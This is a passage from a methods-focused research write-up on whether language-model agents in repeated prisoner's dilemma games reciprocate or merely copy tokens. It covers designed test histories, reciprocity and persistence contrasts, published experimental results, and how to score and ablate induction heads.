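The agent opened with C and has played tit-for-tat since. For round 7, tit-for-tat and partner copying both give C, because the partner played C in round 6. Context-matched copying repeats what the agent did after the partner's earlier C moves, in rounds 1 and 3. The agent played C in the following rounds, 2 and 4, so this rule also gives C.

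Repeating one's own last move gives D. Averaging one's own moves gives one half, since three of the six were C. Round 1 has no earlier partner move to match, so it gets weight 1, and the probability of cooperating for a head in between is

P(C) = (2w + 1) / (2w + 4).

This is 50 percent at w = 1, 70 percent at w = 3 and 88 percent at w = 10.

A model that answers C might therefore be reciprocating, copying its partner's word or continuing its own past behaviour. These explanations overlap beyond this example, because if an agent has played tit-for-tat so far, context-matched copying will continue tit-for-tat wherever it finds a precedent. A model might also start mirroring its partner for one reason and continue because its own record now contains the pattern. Ordinary play is therefore a poor way to tell the explanations apart, and experimenters do better to write the history of moves themselves.

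Invented histories can also fail to distinguish between kinds of copying. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used histories of 5 to 24 rounds in which neither player ever changed its move. Because the agent always made the same move, repeating its last move, averaging its past moves and context-matched copying all predict that move again. If both players have always defected, partner copying and tit-for-tat also predict defection.

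### Reversing the agent's moves

If the partner's moves stay the same but the agent's become C D C D C C, the agent has done the opposite of tit-for-tat from round 2 on. It played D after each of the partner's first two Cs, so context-matched copying now gives D for round 7. Partner copying and reciprocity still give C, because the partner's last move is still C.

For a head in between, the probability of cooperating is now 4 / (2w + 4). It falls from 67 percent at w = 1 to 40 percent at w = 3 and 17 percent at w = 10.

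A single answer to this record is still hard to interpret. The agent's own last move was C, so a model that repeats its own moves would also answer C. A model might answer D after inferring that this partner's moves don't depend on its own, so defecting is the better choice every round.

Changing the partner's last move to D and prompting the model again deals with both problems. Reciprocity and partner copying now give D, so their partner effect is positive. Repeating one's last move, averaging one's moves and always defecting all have a partner effect of zero. Context-matched copying has a negative partner effect, because the agent in this record always played C after a D. At w = 3, a cooperative last move by the partner would lower its probability of cooperation from 83 percent to 40 percent. Comparing the two prompts also cancels any fixed bias the model has toward one of the words.

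A negative partner effect would show that the model uses its own earlier responses as a guide, but not that it does so through attention heads that match tokens. The model might instead infer from the record that its role is to do the opposite of its partner, and keep doing that. If the model answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning, distinguishing these two explanations requires examining the attention heads.

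### Giving the players different action words

Partner copying and reciprocity made the same predictions for all of these records. The opposite-label test, in which L means cooperate for one player and defect for the other, would distinguish them. But the test requires the model to keep track of two meanings for the same label, and if it fails to, its moves could look like copying.

A gentler control gives the two players different words for their moves. The agent chooses between P and Q and the partner between X and Y, with P and X as the cooperative options. When the partner has just played X, partner copying raises the logit of X. Since X is not a legal move for the agent, this does not change the score of P minus the score of Q, and the partner effect disappears. Under reciprocity, the partner effect should be as large as before, because X affects the agent's payoff just as C did.

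Context-matched copying can still occur when the two players' moves have separate words, because the head matches the present X to an earlier X and copies the agent's own P or Q that followed. Separate words therefore work best together with the reversed record. With both in place, the partner effect is positive under reciprocity, zero under partner copying and negative under context-matched copying.

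If a model combines these routes, the size of the drop indicates how much of the partner effect came from the shared word. For example, if the effect is 3 logits with shared words and 2 with separate words, that share is about a third.

A drop could also mean that the model has lost track of who uses which word. If the model is copying, the logit of X itself should rise after the partner plays X, which need not happen if the model is confused. Experimenters can see this only if they record the logits before rescaling the probabilities of the two legal moves to sum to 1. They can also test comprehension directly. Fontana and colleagues asked their models about the payoffs, the moves in particular rounds and the running totals, and the models answered 80 to 100 percent correctly on most types of question.

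If the agent and its partner use different words for their moves, the agent can't mirror its partner by copying exact words, but it could still copy their meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words instead of their exact tokens. If the partner's words were "share" and "keep" and the agent's were "give" and "take", a concept head might make "give" more likely after "share", much as it would a translation of "share". This would look like reciprocity even if the payoffs had no effect on the agent's choice.

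Arbitrary letters have no ordinary meaning to copy, but a head could still copy their position in the rules. If the rules list X first for the partner and P first for the agent, a head could carry over "the first option". This is a realistic concern because in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's games with neutral labels, the model's intermediate readouts depended on which label came first. If the cooperative option is listed first for one player and second for the other, copying the position predicts the opposite choice from reciprocity.

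An attention head might also carry over the idea of "the cooperative option". This counts as copying if the model got the idea from an option's name, such as "share". In that case, exchanging the payoffs of the partner's two options would leave the effect unchanged, whereas an effect caused by reciprocity would change sign. If the options are labelled with letters that have no meaning apart from the payoff table, the model must have used the payoffs to work out which option is cooperative. By the definition used here, that is reciprocity, even if an attention head does the last step.

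### How the format changes the predictions

If each line names the partner first, as in "Round 6: Opponent chose C, You chose D.", matching "You chose" still retrieves the agent's moves. But the last "chose" in the record now comes before the agent's move instead of the partner's. On the first six-round record, a head that copies the move after the latest "chose" would therefore switch from C to D, while reciprocity would still give C.

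The new order also disrupts context matching. In earlier lines, the fourth token before the agent's move is now the partner's move in the same round. At the end of the prompt, the token in that position is the round number, so a head that compares texts position by position can no longer line up the partner's last move with its earlier ones.

Many published prompts don't end with words from the record of past rounds. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prompts list rounds as "You played …, Opponent played …" and then ask for one of two words. When they studied the model's internals, they used this text as a plain string, so the last token is a full stop. Earlier full stops come at the ends of lines, so a literal match would promote the start of a new line, which doesn't help the model choose a move.

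In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the model has to finish with "FINAL ACTION:" and its move. The prompt contains that phrase only in the instructions, once before "Cooperate" and once before "Defect". Literal induction from the phrase would favour neither move, whatever had happened in the game. A head that copied the latest action word in the prompt would favour "Defect", because the instructions give it last. Swapping the two lines would test for such a head, because it would then favour "Cooperate".

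Fontana and colleagues asked for the move in quotation marks inside a structured reply, and their prompt also puts every action word in quotation marks. A head that matches the opening quotation mark would therefore copy from the rules and running tallies as well as from the record of past rounds. In their sample prompt for round 7, the five rounds in the record contain "Cooperate" 3 times and "Defect" 7 times. The rules and tallies add 7 of each, however the game has gone, which raises the share of "Cooperate" from 30 to 42 percent. A long set of rules can thus weaken copying from the record without suppressing any head.

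The same prompt gives both players' points after each round. Points of 5 and 0 are enough to identify both moves, so a head that matches on points matches earlier rounds with the same outcome, which are rarer than rounds with the same partner move. The predictions for our two records would stay the same. In the last round of the first record, the agent played D and the partner played C. The only earlier round with that outcome is round 3, after which the agent played C. In the reversed record, the last round was mutual cooperation. Two earlier rounds had that outcome, and the agent played D after both.

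**Chat turns and summaries.** Some experimenters run the game as a conversation, with each of the model's earlier answers in its own turn. The prompt then ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. If the model answers in one word, one of its own moves directly follows every earlier marker of this kind, and the partner's moves never do. Plain induction should therefore make the model repeat its own moves more strongly than it would with a written record. Context matching should also be easier, because the partner's last move is often close by, at the end of the message that reports the round. Summarizing the earlier rounds in a single message removes both advantages.

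*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) compared the chat and summary formats in a game where 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a congested network for 40 rounds. Agents generally changed route more often in the chat format, whereas they should have changed less often if own-move persistence were the main effect of chat turns. In one version of the game, one route was at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents chose. When the record included everyone's choices and the agent's own payoffs, an average of 4.7 agents took that route in the chat format and 10.9 in the summary format.

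This counts against simple persistence, but less against context-matched copying, because an agent that left a crowded route earlier can copy that move when its route is crowded again. The agents also reasoned in writing before each choice, and the chat format kept that reasoning in the prompt, so the position of the moves was not the only difference. Goodyear and colleagues also found that agents changed route less when the record showed only their own choices.

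When action names span several tokens, researchers should measure the logit difference at the first token where the two names differ. If a tokenizer splits "Defect" into "Def" and "ect", for example, the model chooses at "Def", and an induction head will then readily supply "ect". The routes in Goodyear and colleagues' game were called O-L-D and O-R-D. If each letter and hyphen is a separate token, the model has already written "O-" before it chooses between L and R. Those two tokens precede both L and R throughout the prompt, including in the counts of how many agents took each route, so an induction head that matched only those tokens would mix all of these occurrences together.

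Concept induction heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word and help copy the whole word, so they may be able to promote the partner's action even without a match in the preceding text. A model could then copy its partner more strongly when the actions have long names than when they are single letters.

### Rules against test records

The table assumes lines of the form "You chose …, Opponent chose …" and a prompt that ends in "You chose". Percentages are probabilities of cooperating. In the last column, C and D stand for the agent's own cooperative and defecting words.

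| Rule | First record | Reversed record | Reversed, partner's last move changed to D | Reversed, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, as a form of reciprocity | C | C | D | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D | C | D | C |
| Partner copying | C | C | D | No effect on the choice |
| Context-matched copying | C | D | C | D |
| Repeating one's own last move | D | C | C | C |
| Averaging one's own moves | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
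| Averaging every move after "chose" | 50% | 58% | 50% | 67% |

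## Measuring copying and reciprocity in recorded play

In an ordinary game, the players' own moves determine which outcomes are recorded, so the outcomes that would separate copying from reciprocity may be rare or absent. Researchers can still measure how strongly an agent's next move depends on its partner's last move and on its own.

### The reciprocity and persistence contrasts

Let pCD be the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. The agent's own move comes first, as before, and pCC, pDC and pDD have the corresponding meanings. Two contrasts summarise these four numbers:

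reciprocity = ½ (pCC + pDC − pCD − pDD)

persistence = ½ (pCC + pCD − pDC − pDD)

The reciprocity contrast is how much the partner's last move changes the agent's cooperation, averaged over the agent's own last move. The persistence contrast is how much the agent's own last move changes its cooperation, averaged over the partner's last move.

If the four outcomes count equally, the share of moves that mirror the partner's last move is (1 + reciprocity) / 2, and the share that repeat the agent's own last move is (1 + persistence) / 2.

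The first contrast measures conditional cooperation from any cause, so its name overstates what it shows. Partner copying raises it just as a response to the payoffs would.

For tit-for-tat, the four probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so its reciprocity contrast is ½ (1 + 1 − 0 − 0) = 1 and its persistence contrast is ½ (1 + 0 − 1 − 0) = 0. The table gives the values for some other rules.

| Rule | Reciprocity | Persistence | pCD − pDC |
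|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Repeating one's own last move | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Forgiver | ½ | −½ | −1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate, always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift scores zero on both contrasts although it depends entirely on the last round. It cooperates when the two players have just made the same move. A third contrast, matching, measures this dependence. It is ½ (pCC + pDD − pCD − pDC), which is 1 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0 for tit-for-tat.

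The last column of the table, pCD − pDC, mixes reciprocity with persistence because both players' moves differ between CD and DC. It equals the persistence contrast minus the reciprocity contrast. An agent that rewards cooperation and punishes defection should cooperate less after CD than after DC, so a negative difference looks like reciprocity and a positive one looks like its opposite. But an agent that only repeats its own last move scores 1 and appears to reward defection, even though its partner's moves don't affect it.

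Conditional rates that ignore the agent's own last move can mislead in the other direction. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* defines a model's reciprocation rate as its probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and its forgiveness rate as the same probability after the opponent defected. Suppose an agent repeats its own last move 90 percent of the time, whatever its opponent does, and plays against tit-for-tat. The opponent's last move is the agent's own move from two rounds ago, and the agent repeats that move with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Its reciprocation rate is therefore 82 percent and its forgiveness rate 18 percent, even though it doesn't respond to its opponent. The reciprocity contrast is correctly zero for this agent because it compares rounds in which the agent's own last move was the same.

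### Persistence in 10,000 games

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, calculated the contrasts for five commercial models. Two copies of the same model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and were told the length in advance. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation and told each player to keep its total penalty low. At the basic scale, each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. Every prompt after the first round included the full history of moves and penalties.

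The study mainly tested whether multiplying all the penalties by the same number changes behaviour, which in theory it should not. Han and colleagues used ten multipliers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in five languages. They also gave each agent a persona, a line telling it that it was cooperative or selfish, and paired the personas in all four possible ways. With ten repeats of every combination, each model played 2,000 games.

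The multiplier affected cooperation. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate was 27 percent at the smallest scale and peaked at 91 percent. The contrasts in the table are a by-product of this experiment. Han and colleagues obtained the 95 percent intervals shown with them by resampling whole games.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 (0.227 to 0.258) | 0.288 (0.273 to 0.303) |
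| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 (0.127 to 0.156) | 0.277 (0.263 to 0.291) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 (0.153 to 0.185) | 0.573 (0.555 to 0.590) |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 (−0.107 to −0.083) | 0.749 (0.735 to 0.762) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 (0.175 to 0.203) | 0.690 (0.676 to 0.704) |

Every model showed more persistence than reciprocity, though the difference was small in Claude. With the four outcomes weighted equally, Claude mirrored its partner in 62 percent of rounds and repeated itself in 64 percent. Qwen3 mirrored its partner in 45 percent, slightly less than chance, and repeated itself in 87 percent.

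The shortcut pCD − pDC would have misrepresented four of these models. Gemini's actual reciprocity contrast is positive, for example, but the shortcut gives 0.40, which suggests that the model rewarded defection.

The high persistence seems to be what plain induction predicts when the end of the prompt matches the text before the agent's own earlier moves. Han and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They say the contrasts are descriptive and do not identify a cause.

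They also compared each sequence of ten moves with four standard rules and used a trained classifier to label the sequences that fitted none. These labels are weaker evidence than the contrasts because, across the five models and a sixth reported separately, 94.6 percent of the sequences labelled tit-for-tat fitted none of the four rules.

### Mixing different players

The persistence contrast can be high even if agents ignore all past moves, including their own. Suppose half the agents in a dataset always cooperate, half always defect, and they meet in every combination. Each agent's next move always matches its last one, so pCC and pCD are both 1, and pDC and pDD are both 0. The persistence contrast is therefore 1, the highest possible value, and reciprocity is 0.

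The personas in Han and colleagues' experiment could have created such a mixture. Qwen3 cooperated in 7.2 percent of rounds when told it was cooperative and in 79.8 percent when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the reversal probably comes from the interrogation story, in which a cooperative suspect could be helping either the partner or the police. The size of the gap matters most for the contrasts.

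Suppose that Qwen3 had cooperated at these two rates in every round, regardless of what had happened before. If a is one rate and b the other, the persistence contrast would be

(a − b)² / ((a + b)(2 − a − b)),

which gives 0.54. The persona line alone could thus account for roughly 70 percent of Qwen3's persistence of 0.749, without any copying.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the personas moved cooperation by only about 20 percentage points. By the same calculation, that would produce a persistence contrast of at most about 0.05, well below the 0.288 observed. The personas were therefore only a minor problem for interpreting Claude's result, though they were a serious one for Qwen3's.

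Han and colleagues pooled the four persona pairings when they calculated the contrasts. The estimates in the table use all 2,000 games of each model. A more detailed plot separates the games by model, multiplier and language, but each group still contains all four pairings.

Pooling over languages and multipliers causes a further problem, because both players in a game share them. Suppose both players again ignore the record, and cooperate 90 percent of the time in one language and 10 percent in another. If a partner has just cooperated, the game is probably in the first language, so the agent will probably cooperate too. Pooling equal numbers of games in the two languages gives reciprocity and persistence contrasts of 0.39 each, when both should be zero. If the calculation pooled these conditions, the positive reciprocity contrasts in the table could be too high.

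Researchers can never fully remove such differences between human players, because people have dispositions that nobody can see. This is easier with language models. Two agents with the same model, persona, language and multiplier differ only in their records and in the random choice of tokens. Any remaining link between an agent's successive moves must then come from the record, the round number, or random choices that are not independent between rounds.

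The contrasts should therefore be calculated separately for each exact version of the prompt. This is possible because Han and colleagues have released their game records, but the samples get small. Each combination of persona, model, language and multiplier provides 360 moves that follow an earlier move. At a cooperation rate of 7.2 percent, only about 26 of those would follow a cooperative move by Qwen3. Combining the separate estimates would help.

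Persistence that survived this correction might still not be copying. The prompts contained the full history, so an agent could be reacting to something its partner did several rounds ago. For example, an agent that keeps defecting after a single defection by its partner, even while the partner cooperates, would look in the contrasts as if it were repeating its own last move.

### Repetition when there is no partner

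Experiments without a partner show more clearly whether models repeat actions simply because the actions are in the prompt. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The prompt described coloured buttons and listed each past choice and its reward. They tested Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

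To measure what they call frequency bias, Schmied and colleagues generated histories with a random player and then repeated the last action up to 100 more times. This avoided the pooling problem because the model's own tendencies did not affect the histories. They then checked whether the model chose the most frequent action, the action with the best rewards so far, or another one.

With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time, even when its reward was low. It became more certain of that action as repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action only 14 percent of the time and became less certain as repetitions increased. It mostly chose the action that had given the best rewards so far, and so neglected untried buttons.

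The small model behaved just as expected from simple copying. The large one also tended to repeat itself, but its repetition depended on the rewards. In a repeated game, reward-based repetition would produce persistence too, since an agent that had cooperated and received high rewards would keep cooperating. The persistence contrast therefore can't distinguish an agent that repeats actions that are common in the record from one that repeats actions that were rewarded.

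Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias is left over from pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate text, and that reinforcement learning could counteract it. They trained the models on the rewards that followed the models' own written reasoning. The models then explored more and made better decisions, but still explored less than was optimal. These results fit the idea that copying is a default that later training can weaken, but a comparison of three sizes of one model family is weak evidence that this is true of the models in Han and colleagues' games.

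Models also seem to favour a course of action because they started it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, call this inertia bias. They collected 245 web searches that had returned clearly irrelevant results, so the right next step was to search again with a different query. They presented the results to models either as the output of the model's own search or as reference material from outside. The models were about 15 to 30 percent better at rejecting the results when the search was not presented as their own.

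This is a bias towards one's own choices, but it does not look like token copying. A model that copied its last action would have called the search tool again, which was the right answer. Instead, the models tended to open one of the useless pages, continuing the plan without repeating the action. Zhang and colleagues did not study the mechanism. The two conditions differed in format as well as ownership, because only one contained a turn in which the model called the tool.

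An experimenter could make a similar comparison in a game by presenting the same moves either as the model's own or as those of a player the model has replaced. If persistence is much weaker in the second case, the model is not simply copying whatever moves appear in that position. The label before each move, such as "You chose", would have to stay the same in both cases, because changing it would also change what an induction head can match.

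An agent that repeats an action may not have copied it from its record. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call a tool, get an answer, and later make exactly the same call again. They prepared two versions of 300 histories from Qwen3-8B, one with the most recent completed call and its result and one without. The model immediately repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples when the call and result were included and in 48.8 percent when they were removed.

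Having a record of the action thus made the model much less likely to repeat it, the opposite of what copying would produce. Without the record, the model presumably made the same decision again because it faced the same task and no longer had the answer. Even with its full history available, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result at least once in 29 percent of tasks.

An agent in a repeated game also faces the same rules in every round, so it may repeat a move because it keeps reaching the same conclusion. To test this, an experimenter could delete the agent's own earlier moves from the prompt, so that it could not copy them, and keep the partner's moves. The experimenter would also have to delete the points, because the agent's move can be worked out from the points and the partner's move.

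### Responses to an assigned last round

Pal and colleagues avoided the pooling problem by assigning the outcome of the last round. They ran 50 trials for each of the four outcomes, so rare outcomes appeared as often as common ones. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated and the contrasts calculated from these percentages.

| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Reciprocity | Persistence |
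|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | 0.58 | −0.14 |

Reciprocity is positive in all five models and at least as large as persistence in each. Persistence is negative in three, so these models switched moves more often than they repeated them.

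This is nearly the opposite of what Han and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to pooling alone. Pal and colleagues used different models, gave no personas, and offered rewards instead of penalties. If persistence grows as the agent's own moves accumulate in the record, an experiment with one past round will also miss most of it.

The separate columns are a better test of partner copying than the contrasts. Partner copying should push the agent toward its partner's move, whatever the agent itself did. After cooperating, all five models cooperated far more often if the partner had cooperated too. After defecting, only Llama cooperated more often if the partner had cooperated. Claude and GPT-4o made the same choice whatever the partner had done, and Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less after the partner's cooperation than after its defection,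 by 40 and 46 percentage points.

A fixed pull towards the partner's last letter can't produce this reversal. Adding a fixed pull towards the agent's own last letter and a general preference for L or R doesn't help, because the partner's letter would still have the same effect in both cases. Gemini and GPT-5 must have combined the two moves or used the printed points, which also depend on both moves. Pal and colleagues also told the models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent, and the reversal appeared again in both models at all four probabilities.

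Partner copying remains most plausible for Llama, but Llama's response also depended on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt gave a 1 percent chance of the game ending after each round, Llama cooperated in all 50 trials after mutual cooperation and in none after the other three outcomes. One of those outcomes was exploiting a cooperative partner, after which Llama had cooperated in 49 of 50 trials in the original experiment. The letters in the record were the same in both experiments, and the difference came from one sentence about the length of the game.

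Differences this large can exaggerate what happened inside the model. Pal and colleagues ran Llama, Claude and Gemini at a temperature of zero, where a model almost always gives its most probable answer, so a small change in the logit difference can turn nearly 50 cooperative answers into none. The direction of an effect is therefore more reliable than its size, and 50 matching answers are much weaker evidence than 50 independent decisions.

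Instructions could override the record of play. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five defected after every outcome, in all 1,000 trials. A milder sentence, "Play like a pro", reduced the number of trials in which Claude cooperated after exploiting its partner from 50 to 5, but did not change its responses to the other three outcomes. Its reciprocity contrast fell from 0.50 to 0.05.

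Changing the payoffs affected some models' choices but not others'. In another set of trials, mutual cooperation paid 10 points, a lone cooperator got nothing, and defecting gained a player x points whatever the partner did. As x rose from 0 to 9, GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting its partner fell from 50 trials to 11, and its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 50 to 24. Claude's answers did not change over this range, but no simple form of copying would produce them, because Claude cooperated after mutual defection, when R was the only letter in the report of the last round.

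Pal and colleagues also tried prompts with two past rounds. After mutual cooperation in the latest round, four of the models always cooperated, but Claude defected if its partner had exploited it in the round before. Claude had cooperated in both rounds and its partner had cooperated in the latest one, so Claude would have cooperated if it had repeated its own moves or copied its partner's latest move.

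### Breaks in longer games

Whole games can be less informative than single questions, because cooperative models rarely reach outcomes in which a player defects. Pal and colleagues had the five models play each other and themselves, and told them the game would last at least ten rounds. Every player cooperated in every round of all 15 games. Mirroring and persistence were therefore both perfect, but of the four probabilities, only that of cooperating after mutual cooperation could be estimated, so neither contrast could be calculated.

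A break in such a run is more informative. When the models knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. Its prompt then contained nine rounds of mutual cooperation, so own-move persistence, partner copying and context-matched copying would all have led it to cooperate again.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describes a similar break on a larger scale. In its ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds and stayed above 54 percent through the ninth. In the tenth round, when the opponent could no longer punish it, it never cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly all first rounds and still in 56.9 percent of last rounds. The option labels were randomised, so a bias toward a particular letter could not have caused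 the difference.

The abrupt fall shows that Gemini 3 Pro used the round number and the rules, and that any copying was too weak to prevent the fall. Claude's continued cooperation is harder to interpret. It is consistent with a commitment to cooperating, a failure to think about the end of the game, or a tendency to continue the record. GPT-5 Nano's play is no more informative, since it cooperated in less than 2.7 percent of games in every round. In later rounds it had almost only its own defections to copy, but it had also defected in the first round, when there was nothing to copy.

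Earlier experiments also found that context can prevent a run of defections. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection by the other player, but it did return to cooperation when the prompt said that the other player sometimes made mistakes, as Pal and colleagues note in their review. Since GPT-4 could stop defecting after its first retaliation, the long run of defections in the original experiment looks more like a judgement about the opponent than a loop.

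### Copying that choices can hide

The behavioural evidence is strong enough to reject partner copying as the whole explanation in several of these models. It can't show that the models do no copying, because other influences may be masking it.

Suppose a copying head always adds 1 to the logit of the partner's last word. The logit for cooperation minus the logit for defection is then 2 higher after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects. If the rest of the model gives the two words equal logits, the cooperation rate is 27 percent after defection and 73 percent after cooperation, which looks like strong mirroring. If the rest of the model gives cooperation a logit 6 higher than defection, the same head raises the rate only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent, and an experiment with 50 trials would almost certainly miss the difference. Two models with identical copying heads could therefore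 have very different reciprocity contrasts.

Claude Haiku 4.5's reciprocity contrast of 0.243 could come from copying, from a response to the penalties, or partly from differences between the conditions that Han and colleagues pooled. Calculating the contrast separately for each prompt would still not distinguish copying from reciprocity, because both players used the same names for their options. Giving the players different action words would help separate the two. Researchers would need the logit difference to detect a copying effect too small to change the choice, and a model whose internal activity they can read and alter to trace that effect to particular heads.

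## Finding the copying heads and switching them off

Researchers can do this kind of tracing on open-weight models, whose parameters they can download. Llama 3 8B, a typical choice, has 1,024 attention heads, so researchers start with a short list of candidates.

### Scoring the heads

The induction score puts a number on the usual test for induction heads, in which a sequence of N random tokens appears twice. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define it as

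S = Σ a(i, i − N + 1) / (N − 1), summed from i = N + 1 to i = 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is again the attention weight from position i to position j. If N is 50, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so the score includes the weight that position 60 gives to position 11. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) repeated 50 random tokens four times. About 3 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B scored 0.3 or more, the threshold *Copy-Paste Language Models* uses for an induction head. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 common tokens and reported an average score of 0.34 for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so a typical head would count as an induction head by that threshold.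 Ranking the heads within one model and taking the top few percent is safer.

A head that copies random tokens may do something else in a game, so the heads also need scores on game records. Let e be the position where the model answers, and let p_t and o_t be the positions of the partner's and the agent's own moves in round t. Two sums then describe each head:

partner score = Σ a(e, p_t)

own score = Σ a(e, o_t)

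Partner copying needs only the partner's latest move, so the weight on that move should be recorded separately.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) sorted attention heads by whose moves they attend to, using a small transformer that had learned Othello from lists of moves. In the fourth of its eight layers, about seven of the eight heads attended to the past moves of the player about to move, and one attended to the opponent's. That model was trained only on Othello, so the heads in a language model may not separate as neatly. The next section describes what happened when researchers switched off opponent-tracking heads in Llama 3.

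These scores can miss heads that copy a move in two steps. One head might copy the partner's move to the end of its line in the record, and another might copy it from there to the answer. The second head would have a low partner score even though the model's choice depended on it.

### Why attention is not contribution

An attention weight shows where a head attends, but the head's effect also depends on what it moves from there. Leaving out the final rescaling, a head adds directly to the logit difference

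c = Σ_j a(e, j) (u_C − u_D) · W v_j,

where v_j and W are the value vector and output matrix as before, and u_C and u_D are the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of the two action words. A head could put 80 percent of its attention on the partner's "Defect" and raise the logit of "Defect", lower it, or leave it alone. The copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues analysed in GPT-2 Small lowers the logits of the words it attends to.

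In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the attention weights directly. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then repeated the sentence without its last word. Multiplying one attention weight in each of a few heads by 5 or 10 made GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B repeat the false word less often. The same heads also suppressed the correct word when the prompt contained a true statement, so they were suppressing copying in general. Selecting heads by attention alone could therefore pick out both heads that cause mirroring in a game and heads that reduce it.

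*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared two ways of finding the training examples that promote induction heads. A score based on both attention to the right token and the head's output worked better than one based on attention alone.

Even a head that copies may contribute little to a model's performance. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of up to a billion parameters, some on natural text alone and some with short repeated strings mixed in. The repeated strings raised induction scores but did not consistently improve the models' ability to learn from examples. When they switched off the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer, the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop in performance, so the extra copying activity in the other models was apparently redundant.

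### The mirroring effect

Finding out whether mirroring depends on a head requires a measure of mirroring that ablation can change. The mirroring effect, M, is the partner effect with a fixed sign:

M = Δ(partner last cooperated) − Δ(partner last defected),

where Δ is the logit difference and the two prompts are otherwise identical, including any printed points.

Ablation should be judged by the change in M, because the overall rate of cooperation can make a head look important to mirroring when it isn't, or unimportant when it is. The table gives an invented example with two heads.

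| Condition | Δ after partner cooperates | Δ after partner defects | M | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 3 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| Head A off | 1 | −1 | 2 | 50% |
| Head B off | 2 | 2 | 0 | 88% |

Switching off head A changes the cooperation rate a lot but leaves the model exactly as responsive to its partner as before, while switching off head B removes mirroring completely and barely changes the rate.

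The share of mirroring lost is 1 − M(ablated) / M(intact). Both values of M should be averaged over many records before taking the ratio, because the ratio for a single record is unstable when M(intact) is close to zero. M should be calculated separately for records in which the agent last cooperated and records in which it last defected. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 responded to their partner in opposite directions in these two cases, and averaging across them would partly cancel such effects.

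An ablation that weakens all the model's preferences will also shrink M, so it helps to measure how much Δ changes when only the agent's own last move changes. If this effect and M fall by the same share, the ablation may have caused general damage, or the heads may copy both players' moves.

### Ways to switch off a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. It needs no reference text, so it suits a quick first pass over all the heads. But a head's output usually includes a constant part that later layers adjusted to during training, and zeroing removes it along with the information. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, argues that this makes heads look more important than they are, and uses mean ablation instead.

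Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over unrelated English sentences, while Wang used the same kind of text as in the test. For mirroring, the best reference is a set of game records in which the partner's last move is C in one half and D in the other. The head then still adds what it adds in every game, such as a general push towards cooperation, but it no longer responds to the partner. This makes mean ablation the best default for measuring how much of M depends on a head. However, averaging "partner cooperated" and "partner defected" may produce a state that the model never reaches in normal use.

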